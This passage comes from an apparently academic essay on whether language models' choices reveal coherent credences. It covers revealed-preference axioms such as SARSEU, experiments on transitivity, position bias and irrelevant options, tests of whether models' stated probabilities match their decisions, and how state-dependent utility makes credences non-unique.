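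The purchases can also be inconsistent with every credence. Suppose the model buys 13 rain claims and 8 dry claims when rain claims cost 40 cents and dry claims cost 60, but 6 rain claims and 11 dry claims when the prices are 20 and 80 cents. The first purchase requires a credence in rain of at least 0.4, and the second requires one of at most 0.2.

Echenique and Saito's axiom covers all contradictions of this kind, including ones that involve many rounds and states. It has the unwieldy name of the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. To apply it, we list pairs of payoffs from the agent's purchases, in any way that meets these conditions:

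- In each pair, the payoff on the left is larger than the payoff on the right.
- Each state appears on the left as often as on the right.
- Each round appears on the left as often as on the right.

For each pair, we divide the price of the claim on the left by the price of the claim on the right. SARSEU requires that the product of these ratios is never more than 1.

Each price is proportional to P(state)u′(payoff), with a constant that depends only on the round. When we multiply the ratios, the credences cancel because the states balance, and the constants cancel because the rounds balance, leaving only the ratios of u′. Each of these is at most 1, because the larger payoff is on the left and u′ never increases, so their product is too. In the contradictory example, the pairs are 13 and 8 from the first round and 11 and 6 from the second. The product is (0.40/0.60) × (0.80/0.20), or about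 2.67, so the purchases violate the axiom.

Echenique and Saito proved the converse. If purchases satisfy SARSEU, some positive credences in the states and some increasing, concave utility function together make every purchase optimal. Nothing else in the same data could then count against the claim that the model maximizes expected utility, which is why Andrews recommends the test.

Andrews also proposes a score for how close purchases come to passing. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after we multiply it by a number e between 0 and 1. The score is the highest e at which no violation remains, so a score of 1 means the purchases pass. The contradictory purchases score 8/13, or about 0.62, because at that value of e, 13 no longer counts as larger than 8.

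The theorem leaves open some decisions about how to apply the test to a language model, whose purchases may vary between runs or with the wording of the question. Andrews would count inconsistencies between different wordings as violations. That is reasonable if we want to know whether the model has a single set of credences, but the model could then fail because it reads the prompt inconsistently, rather than because its beliefs and choices conflict. The test also assumes that the agent always wants more money. A model can satisfy this assumption merely by playing an investor, but the credences we infer will then be those of the investor it is playing.

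In August 2026 Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have tested SARSEU or a related condition on a language model's choices, and no such test seems to have been published since. The closest work is Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which estimates how strongly a model's choices respond to differences in expected utility. Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using one task about insurance claims and another with urns like Ellsberg's. Varying the temperature had the expected kind of effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. This kind of measure can show that one model is closer to maximizing expected utility than another, but it can't settle whether any credences and utilities fit a model's choices exactly, as a test of SARSEU would.

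## Whether language models' choices are coherent enough

A model could have all the preferences that Savage requires and still have some that conflict. Researchers began testing for such conflicts soon after ChatGPT appeared. *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023) includes short tests of transitivity, independence and the sure-thing principle. In the same year, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, in tasks about risk, delayed payments, sharing and food. Andrews reports that shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% on average was enough to remove every contradiction, a better result than people achieve in comparable experiments. Tasks with more goods and budgets would give a model more chances to contradict itself. Wen later found that contradictions became much more common when the prompt gave the model an expert role, such as economist.

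### Cycles and fitted utilities

The best known evidence for coherence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who gave 23 models forced choices between about 500 outcomes. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. More capable models were more decisive, meaning they picked the same option more consistently across repeated samples and different orders of the options. The researchers took this as a sign of completeness, but noted that a decisive model could still choose incoherently.

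To test transitivity, they drew triples of outcomes at random and calculated the probability that the model's preferences would form a cycle. It was below 1% for the largest models. A model that settled every pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. But Savage's P1 does not allow any cycles, and 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so even a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 cycles.

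The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately than those of less capable ones, including choices held back from the fitting. Ajayi and colleagues, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, object that such representations are easy to find. Any finite list of strict preferences without cycles matches some utility function, however odd the preferences are. This is a good reason not to be impressed by a fit alone, but it has less force against successful predictions. The fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, two for each outcome, to cover 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so it was not guaranteed to predict unseen choices well.

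Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. The fitted utility might differ, because the scale comes from how often the model picks one outcome over another, not from its choices between gambles. The gap between lotteries' fitted and expected utilities was smaller in more capable models, which suggests that the fitted scale is roughly the one von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would produce.

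A further test left the chances out of the prompt. The researchers asked about events such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, and compared the model's utility for the event with its average utility for victories by individual candidates. This is close to a test of Jeffrey's averaging formula, and again the more capable models had smaller errors. This part of the study bears most closely on credences, but a close match between the two utilities does not determine them. If three candidates have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the party's victory has a utility of 1, the model might consider all three equally likely to win, or be certain that the winner would be the candidate with a utility of 1.

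The models' freely written answers only partly follow the fitted ordering. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. Their instructions give the example of an electric generator that ranges from poor to excellent. They then had GPT-5.5 check that the steps were in a clear order, and kept 100 ladders.

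The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements, which gave 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one comparison statement. A curve passes if this frequency never falls as the steps get better. They tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two.

The models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves had no reversal. That share ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

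A reversal can reveal a cycle, as when a model prefers a good generator to some statement B, B to an excellent generator, and the excellent generator to the good one. These preferences violate transitivity. The mismatch between 97.3% and 59.5% shows that the models usually recognized which step was better but did not carry that judgment over to comparisons with something else.

Not every reversal is a cycle. If the good generator beats B in 19 trials out of 20 and the excellent one does so in 18, the curve fails, although the model favors both generators over B. The random utility models that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allow such dips. Suppose B's utility has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the good generator's has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and the excellent generator's has an average of 1.2 and a variance of 3. The good generator then beats B 76% of the time and the excellent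 one beats B only 73% of the time, although the excellent generator beats the good one 54% of the time. These models do rule out a fall from above one half to below it, but the no-reversal score does not distinguish such a fall from other dips.

The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. The average curve for Opus 4.6 was nearly flat, so its high score may partly reflect comparison statements that were better or worse than every step of a ladder.

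### Identical options and irrelevant ones

Some failures come from how an experimenter presents the options. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models, all answering without reasoning, to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return is likely to vary.

Every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse on both counts. The researchers also tested whether a model that preferred one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, would prefer the first to the third. Four models always did, and the least consistent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so in 85.7% of cases.

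But when both options were the same portfolio, most models almost always chose the same letter. Qwen 3 14B put about 99.95% of its probability on one letter, and even Llama 3.1 8B, the closest to an even split, divided its probability about 58 to 42. As Buchanan and Foster point out, this tendency is harmless when the options are identical, but it matters when they are merely close.

A constant bias toward one label is easy to correct. Suppose a model adds 3 points to the score of whichever option is labeled A, and would otherwise score portfolio X 1 point above portfolio Y. A then leads B by 4 points when X is labeled A and by 2 when Y is. Half the difference between these leads is 1 point, the true gap. Averaging choice frequencies across the two orders works less well. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose X 98% of the time when X is labeled A and 12% when Y is, for an average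 of 55%. Without the bias, it would choose X 73% of the time. The average still favors X but greatly understates the preference.

Mazeika and colleagues take a model to be indifferent between two options if it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. Their utilities predicted choices better when they pooled answers from both orders, but pooling would help in the same way if the models simply favored a letter.

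Buchanan and Foster's last test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. In the simplest random utility model, this shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for smaller changes in the odds, and the averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. For a single choice, a score of 0.920 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.122 a factor of about 15. The third portfolio rarely changed which of the original two a model favored unless they were close.

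More general random utility models allow the odds to change, but even those did not fit the choices GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash made between watches. Both language models are newer than the ones in these studies.

### Noise or incoherence

Random utility models treat the variation in a language model's answers as noise around a stable ordering. If that is right, many coherent language models will fail a strict no-reversal test. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing a ladder statement is 50% at one step and 60% at the next. With 20 trials at each step, the model will choose the statement less often at the second step about 21% of the time. A curve with six such increases would usually contain at least one reversal.

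Ajayi and colleagues' broader measures partly fit this picture. The models clearly responded to the improvements, but unevenly. On average, the closest curve without reversals accounted for 93% of the variation in choice frequencies. 77% of curves had a statistically reliable trend, and knowing the step helped predict held-out choices for 95% of ladders.

The exact wording of each step is a likelier explanation than sampling luck, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. The wording may push a step's score up or down a little, and a preference for one letter can turn that small push into a large effect. If the letter A is worth 3 points, a step that scores 3.1 points higher than its rival will win in both orders, but one that scores 2.9 points higher will win only when it comes first and is labelled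 A. The choice frequency falls from 1 to one half, although the model's underlying preference has barely changed.

Repeating the same question would not remove an effect of this kind, but rephrasing it in many ways might. If the reversals disappear when an experimenter averages over paraphrases, it is reasonable to call them noise. If the model still favors B over the excellent generator but not over the good one, its preferences are incoherent.

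Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the failures, because they cluster by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that the models have absorbed real disagreements from their training data. But noise wouldn't cause failures evenly across subjects either, since it has the most effect where the options are nearly tied. The comparison also rests on very few ladders, with four for life and species, three for personal freedom and only one for religion.

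Mazeika and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about wording. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabeled the options or put the questions after long passages of code. The two findings are compatible because the list of outcomes runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and two rankings of such a list can correlate very highly even if many adjacent outcomes have swapped places. The models' preferences are fairly stable between outcomes that differ a lot but unstable between those that differ a little.

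### Reasoning and scale

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. These are the shares of curves without a reversal:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made a large difference to all three GPT-5.4 models. Elsewhere it made little difference or, with GLM-4.5, made things worse.

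There is also more general evidence that reasoning helps. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity (another name for the Archimedean axiom). The models complied more often when they reasoned first. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning are unsuitable for economic experiments that assume stable preferences. This is harsher than the verdict of Buchanan and Foster, who tested only one kind of choice and corrected for position.

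A model's reasoning can also raise doubts about what its choice means. In one of Tak and colleagues' transcripts, the small model Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20, preferred $30, or was indifferent. It reasoned that it could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered with the letter for $30. That answer is consistent with a preference for more money, but the model expressed no such preference in its reasoning.

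The evidence on scale is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, but in the table GPT-5.4 Mini beats the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4's score with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

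These results are compatible with the earlier trend. Mazeika and colleagues' models ranged from about half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and coherence could rise steeply among the smaller ones and then level off. The two teams also measured different things. A very weak model may produce many cycles because it barely understands the outcomes, whereas GPT-5.4 picks the better of two steps 99% of the time and still produces reversals. Greater capability seems to have eliminated the cycles caused by poor understanding, but not the reversals.

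### Gambles with known and unknown chances

The lottery-ticket method requires a model to take stated chances at face value, and some models do not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models choose between gambles almost completely rationally when they reason step by step, but that without such reasoning their choices are noisy and they sometimes ignore the probabilities.

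Tak and colleagues examined one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. They offered it choices between a certain sum and a chance of a larger one, varying the sums and the chance. The model switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. It gave each stated probability a weight close to the probability itself, which makes it a better subject in this respect than most people, who tend to distort probabilities.

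However, the model also strongly preferred known chances. The researchers offered it a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with the same prize but an unknown mix of winning and losing results, and it usually took the first. A single choice like this doesn't violate the sure-thing principle, since the model may think the unknown mix contains fewer winning results. To rule this out, an experimenter has to swap the winning and losing results and ask again. A model that prefers the known bet both times behaves like the people in Ellsberg's example.

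The same model violated transitivity in a less obvious way. When Tak and colleagues asked it to price various objects, it would sell them for less, on average, than it would pay for them. People usually do the reverse, which makes them reluctant to trade but does not make them lose money. Suppose the model would pay $12 for a mug and sell it for $10. Then it finds $10 at least as good as the mug and the mug at least as good as $12, yet it presumably prefers $12 to $10. Anyone who sold it the mug and bought it back would make $2 each time. Tak and colleagues think that training in helpfulness may lead models to quote a fair price instead of a self-interested one. If so, the prices don't measure how much the model wants the mug.

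A model's attitude to gambles can also depend heavily on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it refused almost every gamble they offered, whatever the odds. Its refusals were consistent, but an observer could not infer from them how likely the model thought it was to win.

### Which failures prevent a derivation

Ramsey's method and the lottery-ticket method both rely on finding where the agent is indifferent or nearly so. Models are least consistent in these close comparisons, so good average results can still leave credences poorly determined.

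Many of the failures would only make a credence less precise. For the earlier model with a credence of 0.33 in rain, one ticket in 100 changes the gap between the scores by 0.1. If the wording of a question can shift that gap by up to 0.5 either way, the model may switch anywhere between 28 and 38 tickets out of 100. The experimenter could report that range, or narrow it by averaging over many wordings. A constant preference for one letter is even less of a problem, since presenting the options in both orders removes it.

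The size of a cycle in a model's preferences affects whether we can estimate its credence. If a model prefers a bet on rain to 34 tickets, and 32 tickets to the bet, its choices conflict, but they still suggest a credence of about one-third. If it prefers the bet to 60 tickets, and 20 tickets to the bet, there is no credence worth reporting. The usual measure of transitivity, the share of triples that form a cycle, does not distinguish these cases. Experimenters measuring credences should therefore also report how far apart the options in each cycle are.

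The effects of irrelevant options lie somewhere in between. Changing the odds by a factor of 15 shifts the gap between the scores by about 2.7 points, which would move the switch by 27 tickets in this example. The experimenter could get a stable answer by always offering exactly two options. But if adding a third, plainly worse bet changed the apparent credence from 0.33 to 0.60, it would be hard to defend either number as the model's credence in rain.

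Violations of the sure-thing principle are more serious because better measurement does not remove them. If a model undervalues bets both on and against rain because it doesn't know the chances, asking more questions will only confirm the pattern. Savage's theorem then gives no credence in rain, and the theories that weaken the principle can differ on whether the model has one.

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is therefore true if it means that models' preferences do not satisfy the axioms exactly, though people's don't either. The evidence does not establish the premise if it means that models are too incoherent for their choices to support even approximate credences. Transitivity holds well enough between options that differ a lot, and careful experimental design can remove part of the remaining inconsistency. The preference for known chances is a more serious problem, but the detailed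 evidence for it here comes from one small model.

None of these researchers set out to test P4, the axiom that the prize does not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. A simple test would be to find how many lottery tickets a model considers as good as a bet on rain when the prize is a bicycle, then repeat the measurement with a concert ticket as the prize. If the answers were 33 and 34, the difference could easily be noise, but if they were 33 and 60, even after averaging over wordings and orders, the bets would not be measuring a single credence in rain.

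## Whether stated probabilities and choices fit a single credence

A model can rank outcomes consistently without having a single credence that guides its choices under uncertainty. For example, it might always prefer the better prize and say that a patient has a 70% chance of kidney disease, but recommend tests in a way unrelated to that probability. A model's stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found such conflicts by calculating how much a bettor could be sure to win from the stated probabilities. But even perfectly consistent probabilities might have no bearing on what the model chooses. In 2026 several teams therefore collected stated probabilities and choices about the same cases to see whether a single number could account for both.

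### Two tests that assume no utilities

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the probability a model states could be the credence behind its decision. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, what the models would decide about the same patient. The researchers knew whether the patient had the condition, but the models did not.

If a model's stated probability is the credence it acts on, we should learn nothing more about whether a patient has a disease from the model's decision to treat them. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of having the disease, and 40 of them have it. The model treats 50 of the patients, and 30 of those have the disease, compared with only 10 of the 50 it doesn't treat. The stated probability is right on average, but it is the same for every patient, so the model's choices must depend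 on something else that helps distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

A model that named probabilities at random and also acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added a second, which checks whether decisions change with the stated probability in an orderly way. With only two options, treating or not treating, a model should treat more often as the probability rises. But their models had three options: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. As the probability rises, deferring could sensibly become more common and then less common, so they scored each option by how much better it is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. The average score of the chosen options should rise with the stated probability.

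For example, at a probability of 10%, a model might rule the condition out four-fifths of the time and defer otherwise. At 50% it might always defer, and at 90% it might diagnose the condition four-fifths of the time and defer otherwise. If ruling out scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1, the averages are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The model passes if at least one set of unequal scores makes the average rise with the probability, so the experimenter doesn't have to know the right scores beforehand.

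The first test doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities either. Someone who dreads missing a disease might treat every patient whose probability of having it is above 5%, and someone who worries about side effects might wait for 60%. But if either of them gives two patients the same probability, they have no reason to favor treating the one who is really ill, whatever they care about, because they don't know which one that is. The patient's details can affect the decision only through the credence. The agent may even choose partly at random, as long as the chances depend on expected utility.

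The tests assume that the agent cares only about what it does and whether the patient has the condition. An agent that liked treating older patients could fail the first test if older patients had the condition more often, even if it reported its credence honestly. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because, without the assumption, a suitable preference could explain any pattern of choices without any appeal to beliefs.

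They ran the tests on four tasks, with 200 cases in each: structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried some information about the patient that the stated probability did not. To measure this, the researchers trained a program to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The average reduction was 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever.

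The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations the average score clearly rose with the stated probability, and in six more the results were compatible with a rise that flattened out in places. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

Failing the first test doesn't show that a model has no credence. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers typically varied by about 0.1. A model with a credence of 0.4 might report 0.3 one time and 0.5 the next, so its decision could contain information about the credence that the report lacks. Correcting the stated probabilities for systematic over- or underconfidence did not remove the failures, but that correction cannot remove random error.

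Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its data match those of some approximately rational agent whose credences are exactly the probabilities the model stated. This does not prove that the stated probabilities are the model's own credences, because a model that misreported its beliefs skillfully enough could also pass.

### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder accounted for the noise by assuming that a model has one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, and that every answer about the case is an imperfect reading of that number. If the assumption is right, an observer who infers the number from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

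They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey
- whether a particular player is a werewolf, given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them
- which of two versions of a social-science experiment produced the higher average result

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three were questions about how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing between ranges. One called for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four decision problems in three versions each. In the first version of one problem, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, it had to treat missing a sick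 patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, it had to consider a bet that gained four points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected points should switch to screening or taking the bet at 20% in all three versions. The other three problems had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

The formula linking the hidden number z to a decision is simple if we write it in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

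odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β.

Here t is the value of z at which the model acts half the time, and β, which must be positive, controls how sharply the model switches between not acting and acting as z passes t. Suppose t is 0.2 and β is 2. If z is 1/3, its odds are twice the odds of t, so the odds of acting are 2², or 4 to 1, and the model acts 80% of the time. If z is 1/9, its odds are half those of t, and the model acts 20% of the time. The stated probability varies around z.

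Smolin and Wilder fitted t and β on one set of cases. For other cases, they inferred z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order (guessing would get 50%) and accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in answers. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

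They also fitted the formula on two of the three kinds of decision and used it to predict the third, for example fitting it on thresholds and costs and then predicting bets. They did the same with the three domains. The most capable models remained highly predictable even when both the kind of decision and the domain were new, but less capable models became much harder to predict.

For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer guide to what the weaker models would do.

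The models also differed in how closely they followed the thresholds they were given. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the instructed threshold regardless of how the prompt presented the decision. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about costs. A weak model that says 60% and turns down a bet at 2:1 may therefore have a fairly stable hidden number but an unusually high threshold for betting. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such a threshold is a mistake or an aversion to risk.

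Two features of the experiment make good results easier to get. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write down a probability and compare it with the stated threshold. The probability would then really guide the choice, but this might not happen when nobody mentions probabilities or payoffs. Smolin and Wilder also report that their hidden number did well on the first of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because capable models' decisions gave little information about the outcome beyond what the number already gave. But they had inferred the number partly from those same decisions, so it already contained some of their information.

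### How reasoning changes the number

The models answered each prompt in a new conversation, and their reasoning could differ every time. To measure how much this affected the answers, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without asking for a number. They continued each piece of reasoning in five separate conversations and asked for a probability in each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case.

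Choices pooled across conversations can look like incomparability even if the model has a precise credence in each conversation. Suppose its reasoning leads to a credence in rain of 0.25 in half the conversations and 0.45 in the other half. If it chooses between a bet on rain and some number of tickets in a 100-ticket lottery, its pooled answers will be evenly split for any number of tickets from 26 to 44.

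In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave all 16 prompts to copies of each conversation. A model's answers generally predicted its other answers better when both followed the same reasoning, but still predicted them somewhat when the reasoning differed. If the two models had credences, these were partly common to all conversations about a case and partly specific to a single conversation.

People can also reach different estimates when they think about a question twice, so this variation is a weak reason to deny that models have credences. Because estimates can vary in this way, it makes sense to put all the lottery questions to copies of a single conversation.

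### When payoffs change the stated probability

A more serious problem arises if the payoffs change the probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* by keeping the evidence fixed and adding a decision.

One of their cases concerns a student who may drop out of university. An adviser can arrange extra support or hold back. Let c_FP be the cost of support that turns out to be unnecessary (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of failing to help a student who then drops out (a false negative). If the adviser's credence that the student will drop out is p, support has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p·c_FN. The two are equal at

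p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

and support is better above this threshold. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Reversing the costs would raise it to about 91%. The student's record is the same either way, so p should not change.

The researchers first asked each model for the probability without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. They then started a new conversation with the same evidence and a set of payoffs, and asked for a probability and a decision together. They used 200 cases from 20 datasets, five pairs of costs, and eight ways of describing the choice, such as buying insurance or taking a flat fee. The six models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

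After allowing for random variation between answers, the stated probability moved by 0.16 to 0.24, depending on the model, when the models answered without reasoning, and by 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions also contradicted the probability it had given in the same answer. With reasoning, that share fell to 5–8% for three of the models.

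If a model's credences change with the prize, Savage's method fails, because P4 requires every prize to give the same likelihood order. Suppose a model's credence in rain is 0.3 when the prize is a pencil and 0.5 when it is a bicycle. It would prefer 40 tickets out of 100 to a bet on rain when the prize is the pencil, but would prefer the bet when the prize is the bicycle. Asking more questions about the bicycle would only make the estimate for that prize more precise.

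The experiment does not quite show that the small models violate P4, because it compares prompts that mention payoffs with prompts that don't, while P4 compares one prize with another. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.3 when nothing was at stake and 0.5 when anything was. It would show a large shift in this experiment, but its bets could still satisfy P4. Comparing the probabilities given for the same case under the five pairs of costs would test P4 more closely, and using choices between bets would test it directly.

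The evidence on stronger models is more encouraging. In the medical experiments, Yamin and colleagues repeated the probability question with a warning that they would score the answer by its squared error. The warning changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking again without it would. Llama's answers typically moved by about 0.22, twice as much as they varied when the question was repeated without the warning.

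Smolin and Wilder's bets, with winnings from 2 to 19 points, offer indirect evidence about larger differences in payoffs. If a model's credence rose with the winnings, it would accept the 19-point bets even when its hidden number was too low to justify them. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds stayed fairly close to the instructed ones. But imaginary points may influence a model less than the costs of a missed diagnosis.

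Including a model's own stated probability in its prompt can also change the utilities an observer would infer from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) returned to the four medical tasks and estimated the utilities that best explained each model's decisions, taking its stated probabilities as its credences. Those utilities and probabilities correctly predicted 61–82% of the decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers put the model's stated probability into the decision prompt, the share rose to 85–100%, but the models also deferred less, as if they now assigned deferral a lower utility.

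### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can reduce these inconsistencies by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned their six small models to repeat the probability each had given before the prompt included the payoffs, and to choose the action that probability implied. They didn't use the true outcomes in training, so they were training the models for consistency rather than accuracy.

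In the models trained to answer without reasoning, the shift in stated probability fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decisions improved too, but less reliably. When the training examples left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trading contracts, these models still contradicted their own probabilities in 16–43% of decisions described that way. Subjects absent from training did little to worsen the decisions, but increased the shift in probability two- or threefold. If the models had learned one general procedure, we would expect the improvements in stated probabilities and in decisions to transfer in the same way.

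Training can also improve decisions while leaving stated probabilities almost unchanged. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for good decisions about weather warnings, medical cases and tables of data. Its decisions became much better, especially for weather and medicine, but its stated probabilities improved only slightly. In the table experiment, the improvement extended to costs that were not in the training examples, so the model had not just memorized an answer for each threshold.

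Someone who infers credences from choices would say that this training gave the model better-informed credences, while someone who relies on stated probabilities would say that it taught the model to act well without knowing why. The benefit was much smaller when the model had to state its probability before deciding. This complicates both interpretations, because the model's choices depended on whether it had already stated a probability in the conversation.

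Sun and colleagues' tests of newer models suggest that reasoning helps them choose in line with the probabilities they state. On their simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning gave accurate probabilities and chose correctly at every threshold. Without reasoning, it often chose badly, and even when the prompt supplied the probability, it picked the better action only 87–90% of the time.

### What the choices determine without the reports

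A number can predict a model's choices without being a credence derived from preferences alone. Smolin and Wilder's formula uses only the ratio between the odds of the hidden number z and the odds of the threshold t, so tripling both odds in every case leaves the predicted decisions unchanged. A model that usually screens patients once its credence in kidney disease passes 10% behaves like a model that has a 25% threshold and whose credences have three times the odds. The first acts as if missing the disease were nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, and the second as if it were three times as bad.

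Smolin and Wilder rule out the second description by requiring the stated probability to equal z on average. Yamin and colleagues rule it out by using the stated probability as the credence when they estimate the model's costs. Relying on verbal reports may be a reasonable answer to non-uniqueness, but it gives up the aim of deriving credences from preferences alone.

A high correlation between stated and inferred probabilities doesn't show that they are equal. A model that always acted as if events were half as likely as it said would have a correlation of 1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 reasoning traces from five models, which is good evidence that stated and inferred probabilities tend to rise and fall together.

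Payoffs stated in the prompt can set the scale without a verbal report. If a model accepts a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise, but refuses the same bet when the gain is only two points, its credence should be between 20% and 33%. This is close to Savage's method, except that the experimenter supplies the utilities instead of deriving them, so the model has to adopt them. When Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs from half their prompts, small untrained models answering without reasoning correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11–43% of the time. If a model still makes a choice when costs are missing, it must be using costs that the prompt did not supply.

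Even a model whose goal is to earn points may not value them equally in every state. If a point is worth half as much to it when the patient is sick as when the patient is healthy, the same two choices imply a credence between 33% and 50%.

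## How state-dependent utility makes credence non-unique

The case of points that are worth less when the patient is sick is one instance of a general result. Suppose an agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates, and let p and u be the credences and utilities that Savage's theorem assigns to it. If the agent's utilities may vary with the state, any other credences q that give every state a positive probability fit its preferences exactly as well as p does.

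### The proof

Assume that there are finitely many states and that p gives each of them a positive probability. If f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, the expected utility of f is the sum over all states of p(s)u(f(s)). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) changes nothing, so

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)]u(f(s)).

The right-hand side is also an expected utility, with credences q and utility [p(s)/q(s)]u(x) for an outcome x in state s. Every act has the same value on both sides, so both rank the acts in the same order. Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, but Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that the finite case omits nothing that matters for uniqueness.

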